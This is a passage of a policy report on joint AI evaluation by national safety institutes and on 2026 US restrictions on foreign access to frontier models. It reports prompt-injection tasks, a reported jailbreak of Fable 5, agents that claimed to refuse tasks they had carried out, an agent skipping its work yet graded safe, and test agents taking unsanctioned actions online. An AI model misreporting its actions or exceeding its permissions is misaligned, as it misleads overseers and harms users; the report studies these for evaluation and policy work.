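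The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, except for some outliers in categories such as privacy. Human reviewers disagreed with them in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi, for which less training data may be available. A team that relied on the automated grader could have wrongly concluded that the safeguards worked about equally well in every language. However, reviewers working in the same language interpreted the grading rules differently, some languages had few reviewers, and the published results come from a single run.

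The institutes also tested Mistral Large on two cybersecurity tests, one public and one that France had developed. Japan and South Korea translated the questions, and the British team ran more than 130,000 of them, with a limit of 100 messages and ten attempts at each task. Having learned from the pilot, the institutes agreed on all the cybersecurity prompts beforehand, which saved time reconciling the results.

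### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools such as email or a browser. The first results came out in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. All of the Network's ten members except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led a separate strand on cybersecurity.

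For the work on fraud and leaks, the institutes adapted tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. This gave 156 tasks in each language, of three kinds:

- In 93 tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused.
- In 38 tasks the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction (a prompt injection). The agent passed if it ignored or refused that instruction.
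- In 25 tasks the request was harmless but vague or risky. The agent passed if it did the job without harm or asked for clarification.

Singapore ran the tasks once in each language on its own testing platform, Moonshot. Other institutes translated the tasks and judged the agents' actions. The automated grades were kept off the main scoring sheet so they would not influence the reviewers. Model A was a large model available only through its developer, and Model B was a smaller model with public weights.

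| Language | Institute that judged the answers | Model A, % passed | Model B, % passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Singapore, checked by Australia, Japan and South Korea | 57 | 24 |
| Farsi | Canada | 47 | 21 |
| French | France | 51 | 35 |
| Hindi | Singapore | 48 | 26 |
| Japanese | Japan | about 52 | about 25 |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 51 | 20 |
| Korean | South Korea | 40 | 20 |
| Mandarin | Australia | about 39 | about 27 |
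| Telugu | Canada | about 33 | about 14 |

The Japanese and Mandarin figures are weighted averages of the pass rates for each kind of task, assuming that the Japanese team labelled the models as the main report does. The Telugu figures are the lowest in the reported range, which matches the drop from English that the Canadian team described. The averages across all nine languages are close to the 46% and 23% that Seah and colleagues report.

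Most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, chance gives a margin of about eight points either way. Model A's results in Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese and Kiswahili are therefore practically the same, while the drop from English to Telugu is probably real. The national appendices also give different English pass rates for Model A (57.1%, 59.5% and 60%), perhaps because the teams treated unclassifiable answers differently.

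These pass rates are far below those of the earlier conversational tests. The best results for a single model and type of task were around 60–70%, compared with about 99% before. But the two sets of rates measure different things, because the models, topics, number of questions and definition of a pass all changed. An agent could now fail because it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate a tool. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. Seah and colleagues think the results may still indicate that agents are harder to make safe, which is plausible, but the results can't be used to estimate how much harder.

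### What speakers of each language noticed

Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account of the same tests, one model disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases on average and the other in about 28%. The disagreement was generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The automated graders were usually too lenient, although for Mandarin they were stricter than the Australian reviewers.

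In one task, Kenya's institute asked two agents to pose as customer service at Safaricom, a telephone company there, and send a customer a false link for changing the PIN of a mobile payment account. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. In another Kenyan task, involving a fraudulent payment code, both agents complied in both languages. One automated grader marked this as a failure in English but a pass in Telugu, so a team that used only this grader would have missed the fault in Telugu.

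The Canadian reviewers found that a higher pass rate could be misleading. Model B's pass rate on tests for leaks of sensitive information was eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The reviewers attribute this to incompetence, because in Farsi the model often could not follow the malicious instruction or operate the tool. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

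The Korean team compared 239 results for the same tasks in English and Korean. In 50 cases the agents passed in English but failed in Korean, and in nine the reverse happened. The team also saw agents warn against a task and then do it, or do it and then claim to have refused. A grader that looked only at the final message could easily miss the false claims of refusal.

Human reviewers also disagreed with each other over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and some marked an unclear case as a pass or a fail where others left it unclassified. The disagreement rates therefore reflect some human inconsistency as well as machine error.

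The exercise shows that language skills matter, but it does not show that they have to come from abroad. Canada judged the answers in Farsi and Telugu, Australia judged those in Mandarin, and Singapore those in Hindi, without the involvement of the governments of Iran, China or India. The contributor lists give names but not citizenship, so some of the reviewers may have been foreign nationals.

Knowledge of local conditions is harder to replace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, argues that an answer that is low-risk in one place may be dangerous in another, because infrastructure, institutions and attackers' behaviour differ. The Kenyan institute knew which payment service a fraudster would imitate. The Singaporean team replaced that service with an Indian one when it translated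 the tasks into Hindi, to keep them realistic.

But Kenya could write its tasks at home and send them to Singapore. A Kenyan fraud specialist would need to join the testing team only if the work involved a model or answers that could not leave the building. Local knowledge is therefore a better reason to second staff to secret tests than to tests of public models.

### How settings changed the cyber scores

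In the cyber strand, the United Kingdom, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the same two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, on two models with public weights, called E and F. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the AI Office as one of three members that ran these evaluations. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. In the tasks, an agent must find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier.

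All three teams first ran the tests with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task. Each team then varied different settings and kept the rest fixed. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. A claim that a model "solves two-thirds of cyber tasks" therefore means little unless the benchmark is named.

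Several other choices could change a result or its interpretation.

**Temperature** controls how randomly a model chooses its next words. When the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, Model E tried far more varied actions, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F hardly changed, probably because other settings already limited its randomness. In the strand on fraud and leaks, South Korea tested Model A at eleven temperatures and found no significant effect. Two teams using different temperatures could therefore get similar scores for one model but quite different scores for another.

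**The number of attempts** affects both the uncertainty and the definition of success. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, one team may report that average, while another may report the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The second figure is more useful when the concern is a determined attacker, who can keep trying. In the actual tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

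**Limits on length** can stop an agent before it finds the answer. Model E used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the allowance produced almost no more successes. Failed runs averaged 133 messages, against 28 for successful ones, so the 100-message limit from the second exercise would have cut off many failures but probably few successes. That might change with more capable models that make good use of long runs.

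Faults in a test can make a model look less capable than it is. The instructions for one Intercode question gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the computing environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. More capable agents might have found a way around these faults, but the scores may still understate what the models could do.

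Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, partly because agents that lost one tool often did the same work with another.

Seah and colleagues seem to have made a mistake in their summary of the cyber findings. Their analysis shows that higher temperatures harmed Model E, but the summary names Model F instead. UK AISI's public account also names Model F. The mistake is minor, but it suggests that even with contributors from nine members, there is no guarantee that anyone will check the conclusions against the data.

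### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

In June 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes published a more direct comparison of two national teams. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe 12 scenarios, six from each institute, in which an agent handled confidential information during ordinary office work. In one, the agent had to send another company a summary of a meeting without revealing that the agent's employer was considering suing that company.

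Each institute tested the same three models ten times on each of the 12 scenarios, for a total of 360 runs per institute. They used the same scoring criteria and the same AI model as grader, but each built its own software to run the tests. The table shows how often an agent completed the whole task correctly and safely. A given letter may refer to a different model than it did in the previous exercise.

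| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's test, % | South Korea's test, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore | C | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| South Korea | A | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| South Korea | B | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| South Korea | C | 19.2 | 18.3 |

In five of the six pairs, the two scores differ by no more than five points. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap is 23 points. Almost all of that gap came from how often the agent did the job correctly. Model B handled the data safely in nearly every run of both versions, so the two institutes would have given the same advice about its safety but different advice about its usefulness.

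The two systems differed in several ways, and Baek and colleagues do not trace the gap to a single cause. In Singapore's system, an AI model playing the user talked directly to the agent, while in South Korea's the agent had to call this simulated user as a tool. Singapore limited runs to 60 steps and South Korea to 150 messages, which cannot be converted exactly because one step may produce several messages. On the Korean scenarios, Singapore also excluded 17 runs that had not finished within the limit, while South Korea excluded none.

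Automated grading worked much better here than in the third exercise. Human reviewers checked about 10% of the runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in South Korea's. The institutes had broken each task into 5 to 15 narrow questions, such as whether any email disclosed an access key. These leave less room for disagreement than a broad question such as whether the agent behaved safely. The different tasks and grader could also have contributed to the improvement.

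Some judgements still needed a person. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise reports and remove sensitive details, but it read only the titles. The grader marked the run as safe because nothing had leaked, which would have rewarded the agent for not doing its work. The human reviewer decided that the run had not tested the agent's ability to protect the data.

### British and American tests for developers

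Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the two models that the British and American institutes tested together in 2024, so those results are mainly of historical interest. In 2025 the two institutes also examined safeguards at both companies. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which shows that such work can uncover real weaknesses in a product. The Network's exercises were not designed to do that.

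These projects are closer to the work a mixed team would probably do, because the evaluators needed access that the public did not have. But Britain and the United States are close allies, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what would happen if an evaluator's own government distrusted the host.

### Shared tools and the 2026 guidance

The institutes have found it easier to share software than staff. The 2024 pilot used two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, which is UK AISI's framework for running tests and recording what a model does. The British team used Inspect again for the cyber tests in the second exercise, and South Korea built its half of the 2026 comparison on it. The third exercise used CAISI's published code for Cybench. Shared software lets an institute examine and reuse another's methods without hiring or vetting its staff.

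Users of the same testing tool can still get different results because they choose their own settings. The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, addresses this problem in its first best-practice document, which it completed in July 2026 for independent evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The document covers automated tests, which *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2026) describes as repeatable tests that score each answer without direct human judgement.

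UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) covers four subjects. Evaluators should define a test's purpose and choose a suitable benchmark. They should make results comparable by attending to the model's settings and the scoring rules. They should also work in stages to draw out the performance relevant to the test's purpose, and keep proper logs and look for faults. Nearly all of this would have helped the three teams in 2024, whose scores differed because the teams used different methods of answer extraction, length limits and prompts.

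The members had earlier disagreed about how much evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute has since proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry department, ISED. The institute favours as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method but would withhold sensitive details, such as questions about weapons or successful ways around safeguards. According to UK AISI, withholding these details should prevent misuse and keep test questions out of training data. The proposal works well for public reports, but two institutes that want to explain why their results on a weapons test differ would still have to exchange the withheld details.

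The guidance is also least developed for testing agents, where the recent exercises had the most trouble. It covers automated tests of language models, and the members plan to give particular attention to agents in later documents. None of the four subjects concerns team composition.

### Missing countries and easy access

China took part in none of these exercises. The United States helped lead the 2024 pilot and contributed analysis to the cyber part of the second exercise. But it is missing from the participants listed in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the full report on that exercise, and from the author list of the third. The United States remains a member of the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the members' earlier agreement on methods, and the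 2026 guidance builds on a NIST publication. The country seems to have been more involved in the work on common standards than in the joint tests.

The institutes also avoided most of the legal obstacles to mixed staffing. In the Network's exercises and the Singaporean-Korean test, they used models with public weights or models available through the developer's ordinary service. The tasks concerned languages, fraud, office data and standard cyber exercises, and many were already published. Nobody had to show a foreign colleague an unreleased model or the answers to a secret test about weapons, so the joint tests did not establish whether the institutes would cooperate as readily if they needed clearances and export licences.

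The participants had little reason to lie. When their 2024 results differed, Singapore, Britain and the United States opened their logs and looked for a mistake. A government that wanted to hide a dangerous result could refuse to share its logs, or edit them first. Cheating would also be hard to recognise, since honest teams can differ by as much as the 23 points that separated Singapore and South Korea. If an American and a Chinese team reported scores ten points apart, neither government could infer dishonesty from the difference alone. The two governments would have to agree on the software and settings beforehand, and probably watch each other run the test.

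Joint tests do not show whether a mixed team would have done better, because every institute kept its own staff. Singapore and South Korea could partly test this with an inexpensive experiment. They could each build a new test separately, then each build another after exchanging one engineer, and check whether their results agreed more closely the second time. Even a clear improvement would show only that the exchange helped two friendly teams understand each other's methods.

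## Access refused or delayed on national grounds in 2026

All of the Network's institutes had access to the models used in their joint exercises. Evaluators of the strongest restricted models need the developer's consent, and in 2026 it became clear that they may also need the US government's. Two disputes that year concerned Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Letters and a company statement document the first fairly well, but much of the public information about the second comes from unnamed officials.

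### The letters of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model that it had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. In the weeks before the launch, UK AISI, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts their combined effort at thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

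A researcher at Amazon then reported a way round them. Amazon's chief executive passed the information to US officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter.

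Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. The company called the order disproportionate and said the reported method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws. It also said other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. The Commerce Department declined to comment, so the public description of the weakness comes from Anthropic, which had the largest stake in the matter.

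Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation on the list was American. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

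### Whom the letters affected

The letter used the legal term "foreign person", which excludes US permanent residents, although news reports described a ban on foreign nationals. The letter also covered places. An American working in London is not a foreign person, but giving them the model there would still have meant sending it abroad. The table applies the wording of the two letters to Mythos 5.

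| Evaluator | From 12 June | From 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident at Anthropic in California | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Foreign person employed by Anthropic | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Foreign person employed by a listed American organisation | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| British national at UK AISI in London | Licence needed | Licence needed |
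| American at UK AISI in London | Licence needed | Licence needed |

In the earlier example of a Californian company with five evaluators, the Chinese member could not work on weapons tests but could probably still test a model's honesty. Under the June letter, if the company had been Anthropic, its British, Indian and Chinese evaluators would all have needed a licence to use Fable for any task, including honesty tests. The company would have lost three of its five testers within hours, whatever vetting they had passed.

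The second letter restored access for foreign employees of listed American organisations before any allied government received it. The part that Reddie quotes does not distinguish between these employees by country of origin. An Indian engineer at a listed company in Texas could therefore use Mythos 5 from 26 June, while UK AISI's American red-team leader still needed a licence in London. In that week, at least, access depended more on employer than on nationality. A foreign evaluator working for a trusted American organisation may thus have more secure access than a separate foreign institute. A secondee's position would be less certain because they remain employed by the foreign government.

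It is unclear whether UK AISI lost access in June. The letter's wording covered the institute, and Anthropic said it was removing the models for all users. But evaluators often use special versions of a model, and neither side seems to have publicly clarified what happened to those versions. The institute had access to Mythos 5 at some point that summer, because by early September it had published findings about the model's unsanctioned behaviour.

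The European Union's loss of access is clearer. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later because of the order.

A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot easily check their nationalities overnight. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need controls for doing so. An evaluation team has perhaps ten members, and their employer already knows their nationalities. A developer that kept a list of these could suspend only the non-American members during a similar order. Testing would continue, but only Americans would do it until the order ended.

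### Why lawyers considered the order new

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for exports that other companies may still make without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

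The law firm sees several departures from earlier practice. If the letter treats the model itself as controlled technology, it is the first to do so, since an earlier rule on AI covered only model weights. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, such as a drawing needed to make an aircraft part. The letter did not identify what Mythos or Fable was needed to develop, produce or use.

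The department also treated remote use of a model as an export. Anthropic's customers send questions to the company's computers and receive answers, but the weights stay on those computers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or code. The opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it had none.

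The third departure is that Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world, while the military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for extending the requirement to Canadians or Germans on that ground.

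No court seems to have settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. Once the controls were lifted, the judges may have had little left to decide. The department could therefore send another such letter, and an evaluation body would have no ruling to rely on. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish a control specifying which technical features of a model cause concern. A mixed team could then work out before a test whether its foreign members would need licences.

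### Approved partners

The US government also made informal requests, which need no legal basis and give companies nothing to challenge in court. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, an executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government new models to test for 30 days before general release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. A foreign evaluator would therefore not know in advance whether the order covered a particular model.

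Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relies on one unnamed source, calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. When OpenAI announced the model, it confirmed that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had told the government who was in it.

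Two unnamed people told CNBC that by August the White House was deciding which organisations could join both companies' partner programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays their account and the White House's reply that participation is voluntary. If the two sources are right, a developer wanting to admit a foreign evaluation body to its most restricted models would first have to submit that body's name to the White House.

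### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to approved partners. About a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before the launch, although comparable American organisations had. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. According to the Financial Times, unnamed British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

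The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to admit international partners as soon as possible. It has not publicly explained why the institute lacked access.

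This refusal was harder for UK AISI to work around than it would have been with most models. An evaluator without pre-release access can buy access to a model that goes on general sale and test the public version, but Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale. Its safeguards were also looser than those of Anthropic's public models, so the institute could not learn much about Mythos 5.1's hacking abilities by testing those models.

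Around the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which the British government mentioned whenever journalists asked about Anthropic. The test shows that not all American developers were refusing the institute access, but also that an evaluator's knowledge of the field can depend on which companies choose to cooperate at the time.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in the second week of September, after months of separate talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Mythos 5.1 had replaced it as Anthropic's top model, and Bloomberg reported that ENISA did not have the newer model. This left Britain and the EU in the same position on Mythos 5.1, although only Britain had a long record of testing Anthropic's models before release. That record had given UK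 AISI earlier access, but it did not secure access once Anthropic limited a model to American organisations.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported a possible explanation: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays the official's explanation that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. "This has been our policy with every new frontier model," the official said.

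Anthropic declined to comment on the request, and OpenAI and the White House did not immediately reply, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico report. Several outlets presented the absence of Mythos 5.1 in London as a sign that Anthropic was complying. That is plausible, but no published account gives a date for the request, so it may have come after Anthropic made its decision.

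The official's statement is also hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies had finished with that model first. An American review that runs first can still leave time for a British one if it ends early enough. If a developer makes a model available to governments 30 days before launch, a ten-day American review leaves the British team 20 days, while a 28-day review leaves two. Even 20 days would be tight compared with the 20 working days in the AEF-1 standard.

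If CAISI carries out the American review, its small budget and unstable leadership will also affect Britain. The centre's independence is also in doubt. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government waiting for the centre to finish may suspect that politics, rather than testing, is causing the delay.

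### Access restored

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not name all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan spoke of working with the US government "to retain access", without acknowledging that the institute had lost any.

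This reluctance to comment is not evidence either way, because in January, long before the dispute, Narayan had answered a parliamentary question about other developers' models by saying that the government gives no running commentary on what it tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The policy may protect companies' launch plans, but it means Parliament and the public have to rely on leaks to find out whether the institute can do its job.

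Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. For Mythos 5.1, at least 41 days passed between the launch and Narayan's announcement, and the institute may not have received the model even then.

Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, but he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the newest models.

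Later events support him in OpenAI's case. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

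OpenAI had given the institute the new model before its release, with the safeguards against cyber attacks switched off. The Prime Minister received the findings before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Early access gave the British government, which has no leading AI developer of its own, a specific warning it could act on. But the publication covers only OpenAI's models, so it does not show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its most restricted models.

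### Security, national advantage and lost testing

The senior US official defended the September request as a security measure, and the argument has some force. If a new model can find an unknown flaw in software that runs power stations, limiting who can use the model before the operators install a fix lowers the risk. UK AISI would add only a few users, but its test agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in July, so an American official could reasonably want to protect American systems before another such test. However, British power stations may run the same software, and restricting access would mean British defenders learn of the flaw later.

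The June order is harder to defend on security grounds, because under the letter an American criminal could still have used the reported jailbreak, while a British defender could not have used the model at all. The restriction might still have reduced the number of hostile users while engineers worked on the safeguards. But the department did not publish the evidence for the weakness or explain what had changed by 30 June, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order achieved anything.

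Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a London-based policy organisation, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset to protect. He says a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called the Mythos 5.1 report "just the start of what is to come" and considers any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested another political explanation, that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. No reported statement by a US official links access to online speech regulation.

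RUSI's commentary uses the term "securitisation" for a broader process of the same kind, in which governments come to treat access as a matter of national security and a few officials then decide who gets it under rules that outsiders cannot see. RUSI accepts that some graded access is reasonable, but objects that nobody has published the criteria or given those denied access a way to appeal.

The security and national-asset readings can both be true, but the length of future American reviews would help to distinguish them. A review that ends once American operators have installed their fixes is consistent with a security measure. If allies were still waiting months later, the aim would more likely be to protect a commercial or strategic lead. The October restoration slightly supports the security reading, but Narayan had lobbied for it, so the White House may simply have been doing an ally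 a favour.

Other critics see the episodes mainly as a loss for safety testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trusted cooperation that governments would need in a crisis. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute "has no teeth" if it depends on companies to volunteer their models, and called for mandatory independent testing.

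It is hard to say how much testing the world lost. RUSI cautions that pre-release tests are limited and cannot on their own establish what a model will do in real use. No one knows what UK AISI, or a mixed team in its place, would have found in Mythos 5.1. The history of Fable 5 does not help answer that, because British and American evaluators had both tested its safeguards before the launch, and the report that alarmed Washington came from a company. Anthropic had also said at the launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely, so the evaluators may have known of similar ones and judged them tolerable.

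### Guarantees between governments

British politicians had worried about dependence on American models before the September dispute. In a House of Lords debate four days after the June order, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute predicted that such restrictions "will happen again" and recommended a British model (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The peer declared the connection to the institute, which has campaigned for such a model.

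Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey consider it almost impossible for Britain to compete directly with the United States and China. In a white paper that has not been peer reviewed, they recommend that Britain negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. They also want the government to list the possible loss of access in national risk registers, and to run frontier AI locally where it can, as protection against a "foreign kill switch". The university summarises the paper in *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026).

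Woodward and Rogoyski are mainly concerned with power grids and other critical networks, but a guarantee could cover evaluators too. An ordinary promise of cooperation would probably not be enough, since the British-American memorandum of April 2024 already mentioned sharing model access and did not keep Mythos 5.1 available to Britain. Britain's partnership with Canada cannot secure access either, because neither government can authorise an American company to release a model.

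Company promises have the same weakness. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged "trusted" access to their models for a new British laboratory that will use AI against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* values these commitments at up to £200 million. Another letter like the one of 12 June would oblige both companies to apply for a licence before providing that access, even if they intend to keep their word.

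Britain could pass a law that compels developers to submit their models. The EU AI Office can already demand access to a model and evaluate it under the AI Act. But if the United States forbade a developer to export a model and Britain or the EU required access to it, the developer could not obey both. It might withdraw the model from the British or European market, and the evaluators would still lack access.

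The letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick exempted an attached list of organisations and their foreign employees, could be the basis for a more practical guarantee. The US government could agree in advance on a similar list of allied evaluation bodies, which would automatically keep their access if the government restricted a model again. The agreement could also set a maximum period for the American review and require written reasons for any exception. Washington would surely insist on a right to suspend the arrangement in an emergency, but it would then have to tell its ally.

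Such a list should name institutions rather than nationalities. A guarantee only for British citizens would divide UK AISI's mixed-nationality teams, as the June order could have divided Anthropic's. In return, the US government would want some say over vetting, especially for people from countries it regards as hostile. A joint team of American and Chinese evaluators could hardly count on such a guarantee, because an order that exempted allies would most likely target China.

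## What older international inspectorates show

Rival states have for decades let each other's citizens inspect nuclear plants and weapons sites, under rules that set who pays the inspectors and who may refuse them. The United States may still never promise Chinese evaluators lasting access to American AI models.

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), searched Iraq for banned weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) polices the ban on chemical weapons. Argentina and Brazil run a joint nuclear accounting agency, ABACC. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) was a one-time review in 2019 of how the US regulator had approved the Boeing 737 MAX airliner.

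| Body | Who employed the inspectors | Who could refuse them | What they could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM, 1991–1999 | Mostly their own governments | Iraq had no right to, but banned Americans for a time | In principle, any site in Iraq |
| UNMOVIC, 1999–2007 | The UN | Iraq had no right to | In principle, any site in Iraq |
| IAEA | The agency | The inspected state, at any time | Mainly declared nuclear material and facilities |
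| OPCW | The organisation | The inspected state, but not once it has notice of an inspection | Declared sites, and others after a formal challenge |
| ABACC | Mostly national nuclear bodies | A joint commission approves the list | Nuclear material in the other country |
| JATR | Their own aviation authorities | The US regulator, which issued the invitations | How the US regulator had certified the flight controls |

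### UNSCOM's borrowed staff

The Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to get rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. According to the United Nations, the commission had a Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekéus, and 20 other members, each from a different country, including China, Russia and the United States.

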